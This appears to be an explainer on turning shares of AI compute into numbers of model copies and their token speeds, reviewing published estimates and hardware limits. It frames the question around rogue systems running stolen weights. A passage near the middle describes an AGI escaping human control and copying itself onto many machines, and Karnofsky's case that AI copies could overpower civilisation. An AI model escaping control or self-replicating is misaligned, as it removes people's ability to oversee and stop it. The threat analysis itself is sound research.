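# From a share of computing power to numbers of AI workers and their thinking speed

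## Compute, model copies and tokens

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial-intelligence models. Analysts state it as a stock of chips or as a fraction of the world's stock. Knowing that one side in a conflict holds 1% of the world's AI compute is not enough to work out how many AI workers it can run or how fast they think. Chips do useful work only by running copies of a model, and the number of copies, the speed of each and the amount of human work each can do all depend on more than the number of chips. This question matters most for a rogue system, meaning an AI system that runs under no person's or organisation's control and against human interests. Such a system might start from the stolen files of a finished model, in which case it would need chips to run the model but not to train it.

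### Training a model and running it

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that finds the weights, and inference is the computation that uses them to do work. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. An AI agent that repairs software or searches the web also does so by writing tokens.

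Engineers count both kinds of computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers, and rate chips in FLOP per second. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that each parameter used to process a token contributes one multiplication and one addition. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rest require no arithmetic.

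A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 200 billion FLOP per token. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so it could process at most a little under 10,000 tokens per second with this model. Real systems are much slower. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and memory speed often limits how fast a model runs.

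The rule also leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the text before it. With attention included, the cost is

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × C × H × L

where N is the number of active parameters, C is the length of the preceding text in tokens, H is the number of attention "heads" in each layer, L is the number of layers, and d_k and d_v are the lengths of the lists of numbers that each head compares and combines. For short texts the first term dominates. The second grows with C, so an agent halfway through a long task pays more for every token than a chatbot answering a one-line question. The rule applies to tokens the model reads as well as to those it writes, and agents read far more than they write.

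Training a model takes far more chips than running one instance of it, but a developer only has to train each model once. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train frontier models (the most capable of their day) on tens of thousands of GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI, while a running instance needs a few dozen. On those numbers, a developer that used its training cluster for inference after training could run several hundred instances of the new model at once.

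Epoch calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and expresses it algebraically. Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute available to run it. Doubling I doubles the number of copies that can run, so output equals g(T) × I, where g(T) is the useful work per unit of inference compute from a model trained with T. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other, since a model trained with more compute often needs less at run time to reach the same result. If a tenfold cut in T requires a 10^c-fold increase in I to keep output the same, then output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch earlier estimated c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and the tradeoff typically holds over only a few orders of magnitude.

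Someone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the whole training run, T, and needs to find only the inference compute, I. The algebra also implies that equal numbers of chips give equal labour only if both sides run equally good models. At c = 1, a side whose model had a tenth of the training compute needs ten times as many chips to keep up. The assumption that doubling the number of copies doubles the labour is less certain. It holds where work splits into separate pieces but may fail where thousands of copies must cooperate on one problem. Epoch lists linear scaling with the number of AI workers among the unrealistic assumptions of its own model economy.

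### Instances and copies

An instance is one set of weights loaded on a group of chips. A copy is one stream of work that the instance serves, such as a conversation or an agent working on a bug. One instance can serve hundreds of copies because the chips process many streams together and fetch the weights from memory once for the whole batch.

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. One set of weights takes up 500 gigabytes. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack's total output rises until it handles about 870 requests at once. Beyond that, extra requests only slow down the others. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is about 130 requests. Both figures come from the idealised calculation, before Epoch's corrections for real hardware, but counting each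 instance of the model as one worker would still be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and that factor varies with the kind of work.

Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that all the copies produce, and serial speed is the number that one copy produces. A rack can have very high throughput even when each copy's serial speed is modest.

### The world's stock and its users

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e.

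In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world total at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. This figure counts chips sold by the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), including any that have since been retired. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were in operation by the end of 2025; if it takes six months, about 12 million were.

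Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025. Jason Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year, which ended in the second quarter of 2026 according to a Russian press account of the same work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That growth implies a stock of about 31 million H100e by the middle of 2026. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would give a total of about 33 million. One per cent of the lower estimate is about 310,000 H100e, slightly more than the roughly 280,000 at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis.

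Figures for individual companies stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for five large American developers. The last two columns below show its medians divided by the 20 million H100e sold and by the 16 million probably in operation.

| Developer | H100e used, Dec 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of chips sold | Share of chips in operation |
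|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| All five (sum of medians) | 6,127,000 | | 31% | 38% |

The May article put OpenAI's share of operational compute at 10% to 15%. The September estimate is consistent with that, giving 11% if 16 million H100e were running and 15% if only 12 million were. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates start from OpenAI's disclosure that it ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power. Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which is a better check, and got 1.64 million H100e. Neither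 figure is likely to include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

The May article also said that the five together probably had less than half of the world's compute. That holds comfortably if the world total is 16 million H100e. If the total is 12 million, their combined share is 51%, though a longer installation lag would also lower the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch derives from chips their parent companies had bought.

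A table of owners looks quite different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about 25%. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. Google DeepMind gets less than half of Google's running compute, because Google rents some chips to outsiders and needs others for advertising and search.

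OpenAI devoted about half of its 2025 compute to research and training (some 900,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate) and the rest to inference for its users. In 2024 research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final runs that produce released models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The evidence for Google DeepMind is indirect, mainly a line for shared AI research in Alphabet's accounts, and weakly suggests roughly a million H100e for research and training.

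The chips outside these five companies are also in use. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but the likely uses it lists include work by smaller language-model developers, running openly available models, image and audio generation, biology, robotics, and the recommender systems that choose what appears in a social-media feed.

All these shares have probably changed during 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's new capacity includes all of Colossus 1, which it now rents from SpaceX.

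### The denominator of a share

"One per cent of the world's compute" can mean several quantities, and they lie far apart even for a single date.

| Total of which one side holds a share, end of 2025 | H100e | OpenAI's share | 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | 9% | 200,000 |
| Chips in operation | 12–16 million | 11–15% | 120,000–160,000 |
| Chips the five developers used | 6.1 million | 28% | 61,000 |
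| Those of the five developers' chips that were running models for users | about 3 million | about 28% | about 30,000 |

The bottom row is a rough guess. It assumes that all five developers split their compute as OpenAI did, but Anthropic, at least, gave less than half of its compute to inference. Even so, 1% of the top row's total is more than six times as many chips as 1% of the bottom row's. The larger totals suit questions about hardware that someone might eventually use, while the bottom row is closer to the AI labour that frontier models are doing now. The bottom row is also the least stable of the four, because a developer can move chips from training to inference. The fraction of any stock that a side could use in a conflict is a separate question.

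H100e can also mislead because it measures peak arithmetic, while running a model depends on memory too. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes mostly from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* puts at 50% of peak compute but about 73% of agent-running capacity. A side with 1% of the world's H100e, all in Blackwell chips, would therefore have about 1.5% of the capacity to run agents, compared with about 0.5% if it had the same 1% in other chips. These capacities are calculated, and in a test with an actual model, Kimi K3, a top Blackwell chip delivered roughly half the predicted throughput.

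Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up most of the Blackwell stock and equaled about 8.6 million H100e, could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 if all of them had run a model like Kimi K2.6. The forty-fold range comes entirely from the input length, which is 128,000 tokens per request in the low estimate and 8,000 in the high one. At the same rates, 200,000 H100e of these chips, or 1% of all the computing power sold by then, would generate between 12 million and 465 million tokens per second.

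The next step is to divide the tokens per second that the chips produce among copies of the model. The more copies share them, the more slowly each one thinks. Converting copies into workers then requires some measure of how much of a person's working day a stream of tokens can replace. A share of compute becomes a share of labour only after both sides' holdings have gone through the same steps, each with its own model and chips.

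## Counting copies from the compute that trained the model

The earliest published counts of model copies start from a training run instead of a stock of chips. A developer that has just finished training a model still has the chips that did the work. If it turns all of them to running the model, the speed at which they did arithmetic in training sets the number of tokens they can produce:

tokens per second = (training FLOP ÷ training time in seconds) ÷ FLOP per token

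Dividing the total number of tokens per second by the number that one copy writes gives the number of copies. The method suits outsiders, who can often estimate a model's training compute without knowing how many chips its developer has. Between 2022 and 2024, forecasters using versions of this calculation got answers ranging from under ten thousand copies to three trillion.

### Karnofsky and Davidson

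In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower civilisation if there were enough of them. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute that human-level AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that one copy would need 10^14 FLOP/s to do what a person working remotely can do. The compute that trained the system could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

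Both inputs came from wide ranges. The compute needed to run each copy was set at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Her central figure would have given 30 million copies for the same training run. The training compute was about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, the date Karnofsky had in mind. He added that the report was a bounding exercise, and that he treated the AI as one system from one training run just to keep the example simple.

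His result is in copy-years, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training run took. If the 10^30 FLOP run took 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once and would complete the 300 million copy-years in another 100 days. A slower run on fewer chips would give the same number of copy-years but fewer simultaneous copies.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the method to an existing model, GPT-4. He estimated that its training run used 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3×10^18 FLOP/s. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred it from the Chinchilla rule, a finding that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. That implied roughly 500 billion parameters and 10^12 FLOP to generate each token. OpenAI's training chips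 could therefore produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson chose 10 tokens per second as a generous estimate of everything one person writes, says and thinks.

Later estimates changed both inputs. Epoch AI now estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and outside analysts believe that the model had 1.76 trillion parameters but used perhaps a tenth of them for each token. Those figures would double Davidson's answer to about 600,000 copies, which is a small change for estimates of this kind.

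Davidson's estimate appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where the post *Continuous doesn't mean slow* includes the claim that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. At that ratio, a lab of 300 people would gain the equivalent of 30 million.

Davidson also considered a far more extreme case in a report on the speed of AI progress. The AI takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run, and its developers use another 10^36 FLOP, a tenth of all the compute available that year, to run it on AI research. That is enough for 3 trillion copies. That year's total compute would be several hundred billion times what GPT-4's training run used, so the estimate applies to a much later period than the others.

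### Why the count grows with scale

Davidson expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each generation of models. He imagined successors to GPT-4, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so each model takes 100 times as much compute to train as the last, but only 10 times as much per token to run. If the training run lasts as long as before, the developer needs 100 times the computing speed and can afterwards run 10 times as many copies. Davidson's 300,000 copies become 3 million after one generation and 30 million after two.

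The reason is easier to see in symbols. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, since adjusting the weights costs about twice as much as processing the token in the first place. Running the model takes 2. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens in t seconds,

tokens per second = (6 × N × D ÷ t) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ t

The model's size cancels out, leaving only the amount of training text and the time the developer took to train on it. Davidson's figures for GPT-4, 10 trillion tokens and 10 million seconds of training, again give 3 million tokens per second. A model ten times larger that trained on the same text in the same time would need ten times as much compute both to train and to run, so the number of copies would not change.

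Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and data grow in proportion, so each grows with the square root of training compute, as does the number of copies. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, also concludes that the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies that compute can run. He estimated that a model trained with a large fraction of the GPUs and TPUs then in the world would leave enough compute for at least 20 million tokens per second, or at least 2 million copies at Davidson's rate.

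In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated how much work a 2030 model could do with the compute used to train it. He began with GPT-3, which took 3.1×10^23 FLOP to train and 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token to run, so its training compute could process about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, his figure for human thought, that comes to 3,400 years of work. He assumed a 2030 training run of 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times larger, and multiplied the years of work by the square root of that increase, about 180. He multiplied by another 4 because GPT-3 was four times too large for its training budget by the Chinchilla rule, which brought the total to 2.5 million years.

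Steinhardt then lowered his estimate because developers might run short of text. If only high-quality writing were useful, the ratio of the compute needed for training to the compute needed for running the model would grow 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If models wrote some of their own training data, which takes extra compute per training token, the ratio might grow 300-fold. He settled on 100-fold and a total of 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. His stated inputs produce about 1.4 million, well inside that range. He assumed that training would last less than 1.2 years, so the developer could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

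Steinhardt thought Karnofsky's number a bit high and said that a 10^30 FLOP run would support something closer to 18 million copy-years. Most of the disagreement is about how much computing power each copy needs. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with that training budget would have about 90 trillion parameters and would need roughly 1.5×10^15 FLOP/s to produce 500 tokens a minute. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 was fifteen times lower because it was based on the brain rather than on the size of the model that the training run would produce. Using the higher figure reduces his estimate from 300 million to about 20 million.

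### The estimates of 2024

By 2024 there was enough data on serving speeds to estimate the number of copies without calculating FLOP. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum user called devrandom started with the 24,000-GPU clusters on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models. One H100 could produce about 2,000 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter version, so a cluster could produce 48 million tokens per second. That is enough for 1.2 million copies running at 40 tokens per second each. Measured speeds include delays that a FLOP calculation misses, but devrandom assumed that the same ratio of copies to training GPUs would hold for a model as capable as a person, which nobody had built.

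Aschenbrenner (2024), who had recently left OpenAI, was more aggressive, predicting in *Situational Awareness* that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do virtually any intellectual work a professional can do.) More exactly, he estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon working at more than ten times human speed. He expected the cost of running the best models to stay about the same as they improved. GPT-4 already cost less per token than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price.

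If the cost per token stays level, 100 times more training compute gives 100 times more copies, where Davidson's scaling gives 10. Prices are weak evidence that the cost stays level, since they also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips. If a new algorithm cuts the cost of both training and running a model tenfold, developers reach AGI sooner, with a training run a tenth as large on a tenth as many chips. Each copy also needs a tenth as much compute, so the number of copies is unchanged. Only savings that make running a model cheaper relative to training it raise the initial number, and Aschenbrenner said that savings in training and running often, but not always, go together.

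Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that the chips used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He said the number of copies matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027 but did not publish the calculation.

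In a longer attempt from 2024, participants in an AI-safety course run by the charity BlueDot Impact projected training runs into the 2030s and then estimated the number of AGIs in four ways. For a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030, the estimates range from thousands to billions.

The lowest figures, between 7,800 and 90,000, come from holding the ratio of training compute to compute per token at GPT-3's level. They vary because they use different measures of how many words make up one person's work. By the formula above, a constant ratio means a constant amount of training text, so this method assumes that a 2030 model trains on no more text than GPT-3 did. Llama 3 had already used about 50 times as much text as GPT-3. The participants called this their least appealing method.

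At the other extreme, they assumed, like Aschenbrenner, that the cost per token would not rise. They estimated ChatGPT's traffic at 9 million tokens per second, equal to 675,000 copies of GPT-4 producing 13 tokens per second each, and scaled up the number of copies in proportion to training compute. This gives 6.1 billion AGIs in 2030 and nearly 39 billion a few years later. Almost the whole result comes from assuming that a model can have 9,000 times GPT-4's training compute and still cost the same per token, so a small error in the starting point would matter little.

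In their third method, they allotted each AGI 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, and got 22 million AGIs in 2030. In the fourth, they multiplied 102 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the speed at which an H100 might run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4, and got 20 to 225 million. That chip count is too high for the model. It comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which pairs 100 million H100e with a training run of 9×10^29 FLOP, over four times as large as the run the participants had assumed. Reducing the number of chips in proportion would leave about 4 to 48 million copies. Epoch's own range for the number of chips was 20 to 400 million.

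Finally, the participants allowed for AGIs that need more tokens than a person to do the same job. Here their formula contains a slip. It reads

AGIs = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capability per token)

A model with a tenth of a person's capability per token needs ten times as many tokens, so the number of AGIs should fall to a tenth. As written, the formula raises it tenfold. Inference per AGI has to be divided by capability per token:

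AGIs = compute × capability per token ÷ inference per AGI

Their table of results applies the correction in the right direction, so the slip does not affect their numbers.

They also averaged the estimates for all years together, which gave 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Neither average means much, because each mixes estimates that are for different years and rest on incompatible assumptions. The participants recommended choosing a year and looking at its estimates separately.

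| Estimate | Compute | Speed or cost of one copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10^30 FLOP training run | 10^14 FLOP/s | 300 million copy-years |
| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4's training run | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 copies |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 10^28 FLOP training run in 2030 | 500 tokens per minute | 1.8 million copy-years |
| devrandom, 2024 | Meta's cluster of 24,000 GPUs | 40 tokens per second | 1.2 million copies |
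| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Chips for running models when AGI arrives | 100 tokens per minute | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents |
| Amodei, 2024 | Training cluster of about 2027 | 10–100 times human speed | Millions of copies |
| BlueDot course project, 2024 | Training runs and chips of 2030 | 1.2–13 tokens per second, or 10^15 FLOP/s | 7,800 to 6.1 billion copies |

### Davidson's sum with recent inputs

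GPT-4's training run is no longer exceptionally large. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, about half of GPT-4's total. For example, if a training run uses 5×10^26 FLOP over 100 days, a common length, its chips must average 5.8×10^19 FLOP/s.

The compute needed per token is less certain. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, put it at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP for the best language models. At 10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token, which corresponds to 50 to 300 billion active parameters, the chips could produce between 96 million and 580 million tokens per second. That would run 10 to 58 million copies at Davidson's 10 tokens per second.

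That is 30 to 190 times his estimate for GPT-4. The larger training run, done in slightly less time, accounts for a factor of about 19, and the use of less compute per token accounts for another factor of 1.7 to 10. By the Chinchilla rule, a 5×10^26 FLOP run should produce a model with 2 trillion parameters, and its training chips could run only 1.4 million copies. The illustration assumes a model with far fewer active parameters. With 50 billion, ordinary training on 5×10^26 FLOP would use 1,700 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the whole indexed web has about 500 trillion words of unique text, or some 670 trillion tokens. The top of the range is plausible only if the developer repeats data heavily or spends much of the compute on other work, such as having the model generate its own practice material.

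The sum also ignores that chips work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it. During training the whole text exists in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the weights from memory. A copy that is writing has to finish one token before it starts the next, so even with many copies batched together, the chips spend more time waiting for memory. A typical assumption is that training reaches 40% of a chip's peak speed. Benjamin Todd, who has written on the economics of running AI models, estimated that H100s running GPT-4 reach about 15%. Applying the ratio of 15 to 40 cuts the illustrative count to between 4 and 22 million.

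Counting chips gives a rough check. The training run needed about 146,000 H100e if it used 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100's peak speed is half its 8-bit rating, and reached 40% of that peak. At the rates Epoch AI calculated for Kimi K2.6 on Blackwell chips, that many H100e would produce between 9 million and 340 million tokens per second, or 0.9 million to 34 million copies. The low figure is for copies with 128,000 tokens of input each. Kimi K2.6 probably needs less compute per token than the models in the illustration, so this check, if anything, overestimates the count. For agents deep in long tasks, the count could easily be near the bottom of the range.

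These calculations give millions of copies at 10 tokens per second, but the developer could instead run a tenth as many at 100 tokens per second and get the same output, if the hardware allowed it. Spreading the same training compute over more days would reduce the number of copies, because the developer would need fewer chips. For 5×10^26 FLOP, a 180-day run takes 44% fewer chips than a 100-day run.

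### Whether the training chips are free

When a training run ends, the developer usually uses its chips for experiments and for training the next model. If it keeps training, it can run the model it just trained only on chips that are already serving older models.

The BlueDot participants argued that this makes little difference. Epoch AI had found that a developer does best by splitting its compute about equally between training and running models, and public statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that OpenAI did so. The chips already serving users would then provide about as much compute as those used in training, so the method would give the right count even if training continued, and the count would double if training stopped.

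This treats all research and training compute as if it went into one final run, when much of it goes to experiments. OpenAI probably used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, half of them to serve users. A cluster of 146,000 H100e is about 8% of that total and about a sixth of the share that served users. A developer of OpenAI's size could run many more copies than its largest training cluster can hold, if it were willing to withdraw older models or turn customers away.

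Money is another constraint. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so running a model on the training cluster for 100 days costs about as much as training it did. A company that had spent all its money on training could not immediately pay for this. The constraint is weaker for a model that can do valuable work, because investors would have reason to provide more money and the model's work could bring in revenue. Karnofsky expected the copies to pay for more hardware and treated his estimate of 300 million as a starting point.

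### One training run or most of the world's chips

A reader who replied to the BlueDot project objected to its choice of compute stock, arguing that for most purposes the relevant number is how many AGIs could run on most of the world's compute. If the weights of an AGI leaked onto the internet, people everywhere would run it. An AGI that escaped human control might try to copy itself onto as many machines as it could. Even a law-abiding company would have a reason to expand, since an AI that can do any remote job could earn enough from rented chips for its owner to outbid everyone else for them.

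The BlueDot participants expected competition to limit each developer to its own chips. The reader thought they had confused one company's share with the total. Two companies that both have AGI will bid against each other for a cloud provider's chips, but whichever wins will use them to run AGIs. The participants also argued that a government might keep its AGI on secure machines. The reader agreed that this could happen, but expected AGIs to be running on most of the world's compute within a few months anyway.

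The argument about bidding is sound, but it gives little indication of how long the takeover would last, since chips are under contract and much of the world's stock is already used for paid work. Still, developers can expand by more than a training cluster in a single deal. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has nearly twice as many H100e as the cluster in the illustration. Steinhardt took a middle position. He estimated that GPT-4's training had used about 0.01% of the world's computational resources, but he expected later runs to take a larger share and allowed for only about ten times as many copies as the training chips could run.

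The table applies the same rate, about 74 copies per H100e, to different stocks of compute. This rate assumes that the model has 100 billion active parameters, the chips run at 15% of peak 16-bit speed, and each copy runs at 10 tokens per second.

| Stock | H100e | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster for the illustrative training run | 146,000 | 11 million |
| All compute used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 130 million |
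| AI chips in operation worldwide, end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 0.9–1.2 billion |
| AI chips sold worldwide by mid-2026 | 31 million | 2.3 billion |

The count rises about 210-fold from the first row to the last, although the model and the work each copy does stay the same. The reader would also include consumer PCs, and would allow 10^14 FLOP/s for each AGI, assuming that AGI will not be a language model.

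The row that applies depends on who is running the model. For a developer in the weeks after it finishes training a model, the training cluster is a reasonable first guess at the compute available to run copies. A rogue system that has copied only the weights does not have that cluster, so the number of copies it can run depends on the chips it can access.

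## How fast one copy can think

Faster copies use the chips less efficiently, so total output falls as each copy's speed rises. A developer who can run a million copies at 10 tokens per second could therefore run fewer than 100,000 at 100 tokens per second. Past a certain speed, adding chips no longer makes a copy faster. The tradeoff between speed and number of copies depends on the chips' memory, how many copies share it, and the links between chips.

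### What happens for each token

A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To produce the next one, the processor multiplies the active weights by lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The weights sit in memory beside the processor, which has room for only a tiny part of them at once, so it has to read them all again for every token. A copy running alone on a chip can therefore go no faster than

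tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to phones. Phone memory that delivers 77 gigabytes per second can read the 4 gigabytes of a compressed 8-billion-parameter model about 19 times a second, and current flagship phones do run such models at about that speed.

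An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. A lone copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per weight, must read all its weights for each token. This takes 21 milliseconds, so the copy can write at most 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed, so a chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory bandwidth would run this copy no faster.

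Actual speed can fall short of even the memory limit. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each serving a single stream, reached only 27% of peak memory bandwidth on the H100 but 81% on the L4, a much slower chip. According to the paper, the H100 fell short because the ordinary processor that starts each operation could not issue instructions fast enough.

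Since the processor is idle for nearly all of each step, it can serve a whole batch of copies from one read of the weights at little extra cost. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the calculation, for one chip and short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of copies in the batch and C the chip's FLOP/s. The first term is the time to read the weights, which doesn't depend on the number of copies. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, which grows with the batch. The two are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B), or about 300 copies on an H100. Adding copies up to that number does not slow the others, but adding more slows every copy without increasing the total number of tokens the chip produces per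 second.

This works less well with long texts. For each copy, the chip stores intermediate results for every token the copy has read or written, known as the KV cache, and has to read them back for each new token. Copies working on different texts have different caches, so the chip must read each one separately. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by four Nvidia researchers, calculates that one user with 64,000 tokens of context needs a 15.75-gigabyte cache on Llama 3 405B. Thirty-two such users need 504 gigabytes, which is more than the model's weights take up. This is also why Epoch AI's rack running Kimi K2.6 could handle far fewer requests when the inputs were longer.

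### More chips for one copy

Engineers can also speed up a copy by dividing the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. Ten chips finish the read in a tenth of the time. But each chip then has only part of the result, so the chips have to combine their parts before the next multiplication can start. Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer in a typical model. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so the chips have to stop and exchange results 320 times per token.

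With batches small enough that arithmetic is not the limit, his simple model for G chips is

time per token = L × r × 2h × (√G − 1) + p × N ÷ (G × B)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, and h the delay of one hop between neighbouring chips, about a millionth of a second. More chips shrink the second term and enlarge the first. There is therefore a best number of chips, beyond which the copy slows down, even for someone who does not care about cost. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight on H100s, that number is 26, and the top speed is 234 tokens per second. Those 26 chips have 26 times the bandwidth of one chip but give only about ten times the speed. For GPT-4, on an outside estimate of its design, the best number is 173 chips and the top speed is just 56.

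With the optimal number of chips, an eightfold increase in memory bandwidth doubles the speed, while an eightfold cut in the delay between chips quadruples it. Erdil concludes that the delay constrains large-scale serving more than bandwidth does. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same work, gives the rule that speed falls with the square root of the parameter count, so a model 100 times larger runs at about a tenth of the speed.

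Speculative decoding, a software technique, gets around part of the limit. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The output has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written every token. Erdil found that large models accept 70% to 90% of drafted tokens. At an 80% acceptance rate, a draft of four tokens yields about three tokens per pass, and speed can roughly double at the same cost.

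Erdil's full model also accounts for stored context, limited network bandwidth and the fixed time current software needs to start each exchange of data. Its estimated top speeds with speculative decoding on H100s are 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B and 215 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The Nvidia study is more optimistic. It estimates 743 tokens per second for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 657 for DeepSeek-V3, each spread over 128 chips with current memory and 128,000 tokens of context. Much of the difference from Erdil's estimate comes from the assumed delay. Davies and colleagues allow 1.5 microseconds per exchange and nothing for software, while Erdil allows at least 6.8 microseconds plus another 4 to launch the next operation. With newer memory or processors that hold the whole model on the chip, Davies and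 colleagues expect 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second. They think reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new ways of producing several tokens at once.

Nobody would normally run a system at its maximum serial speed. In one of the study's examples, 128 chips serve Llama 3 70B to a single user at 2,059 tokens per second. Slowing to 1,913 tokens per second per user, a loss of less than 10%, lets the system serve enough other users to raise output per watt nearly thirtyfold.

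### The AI 2027 calculation

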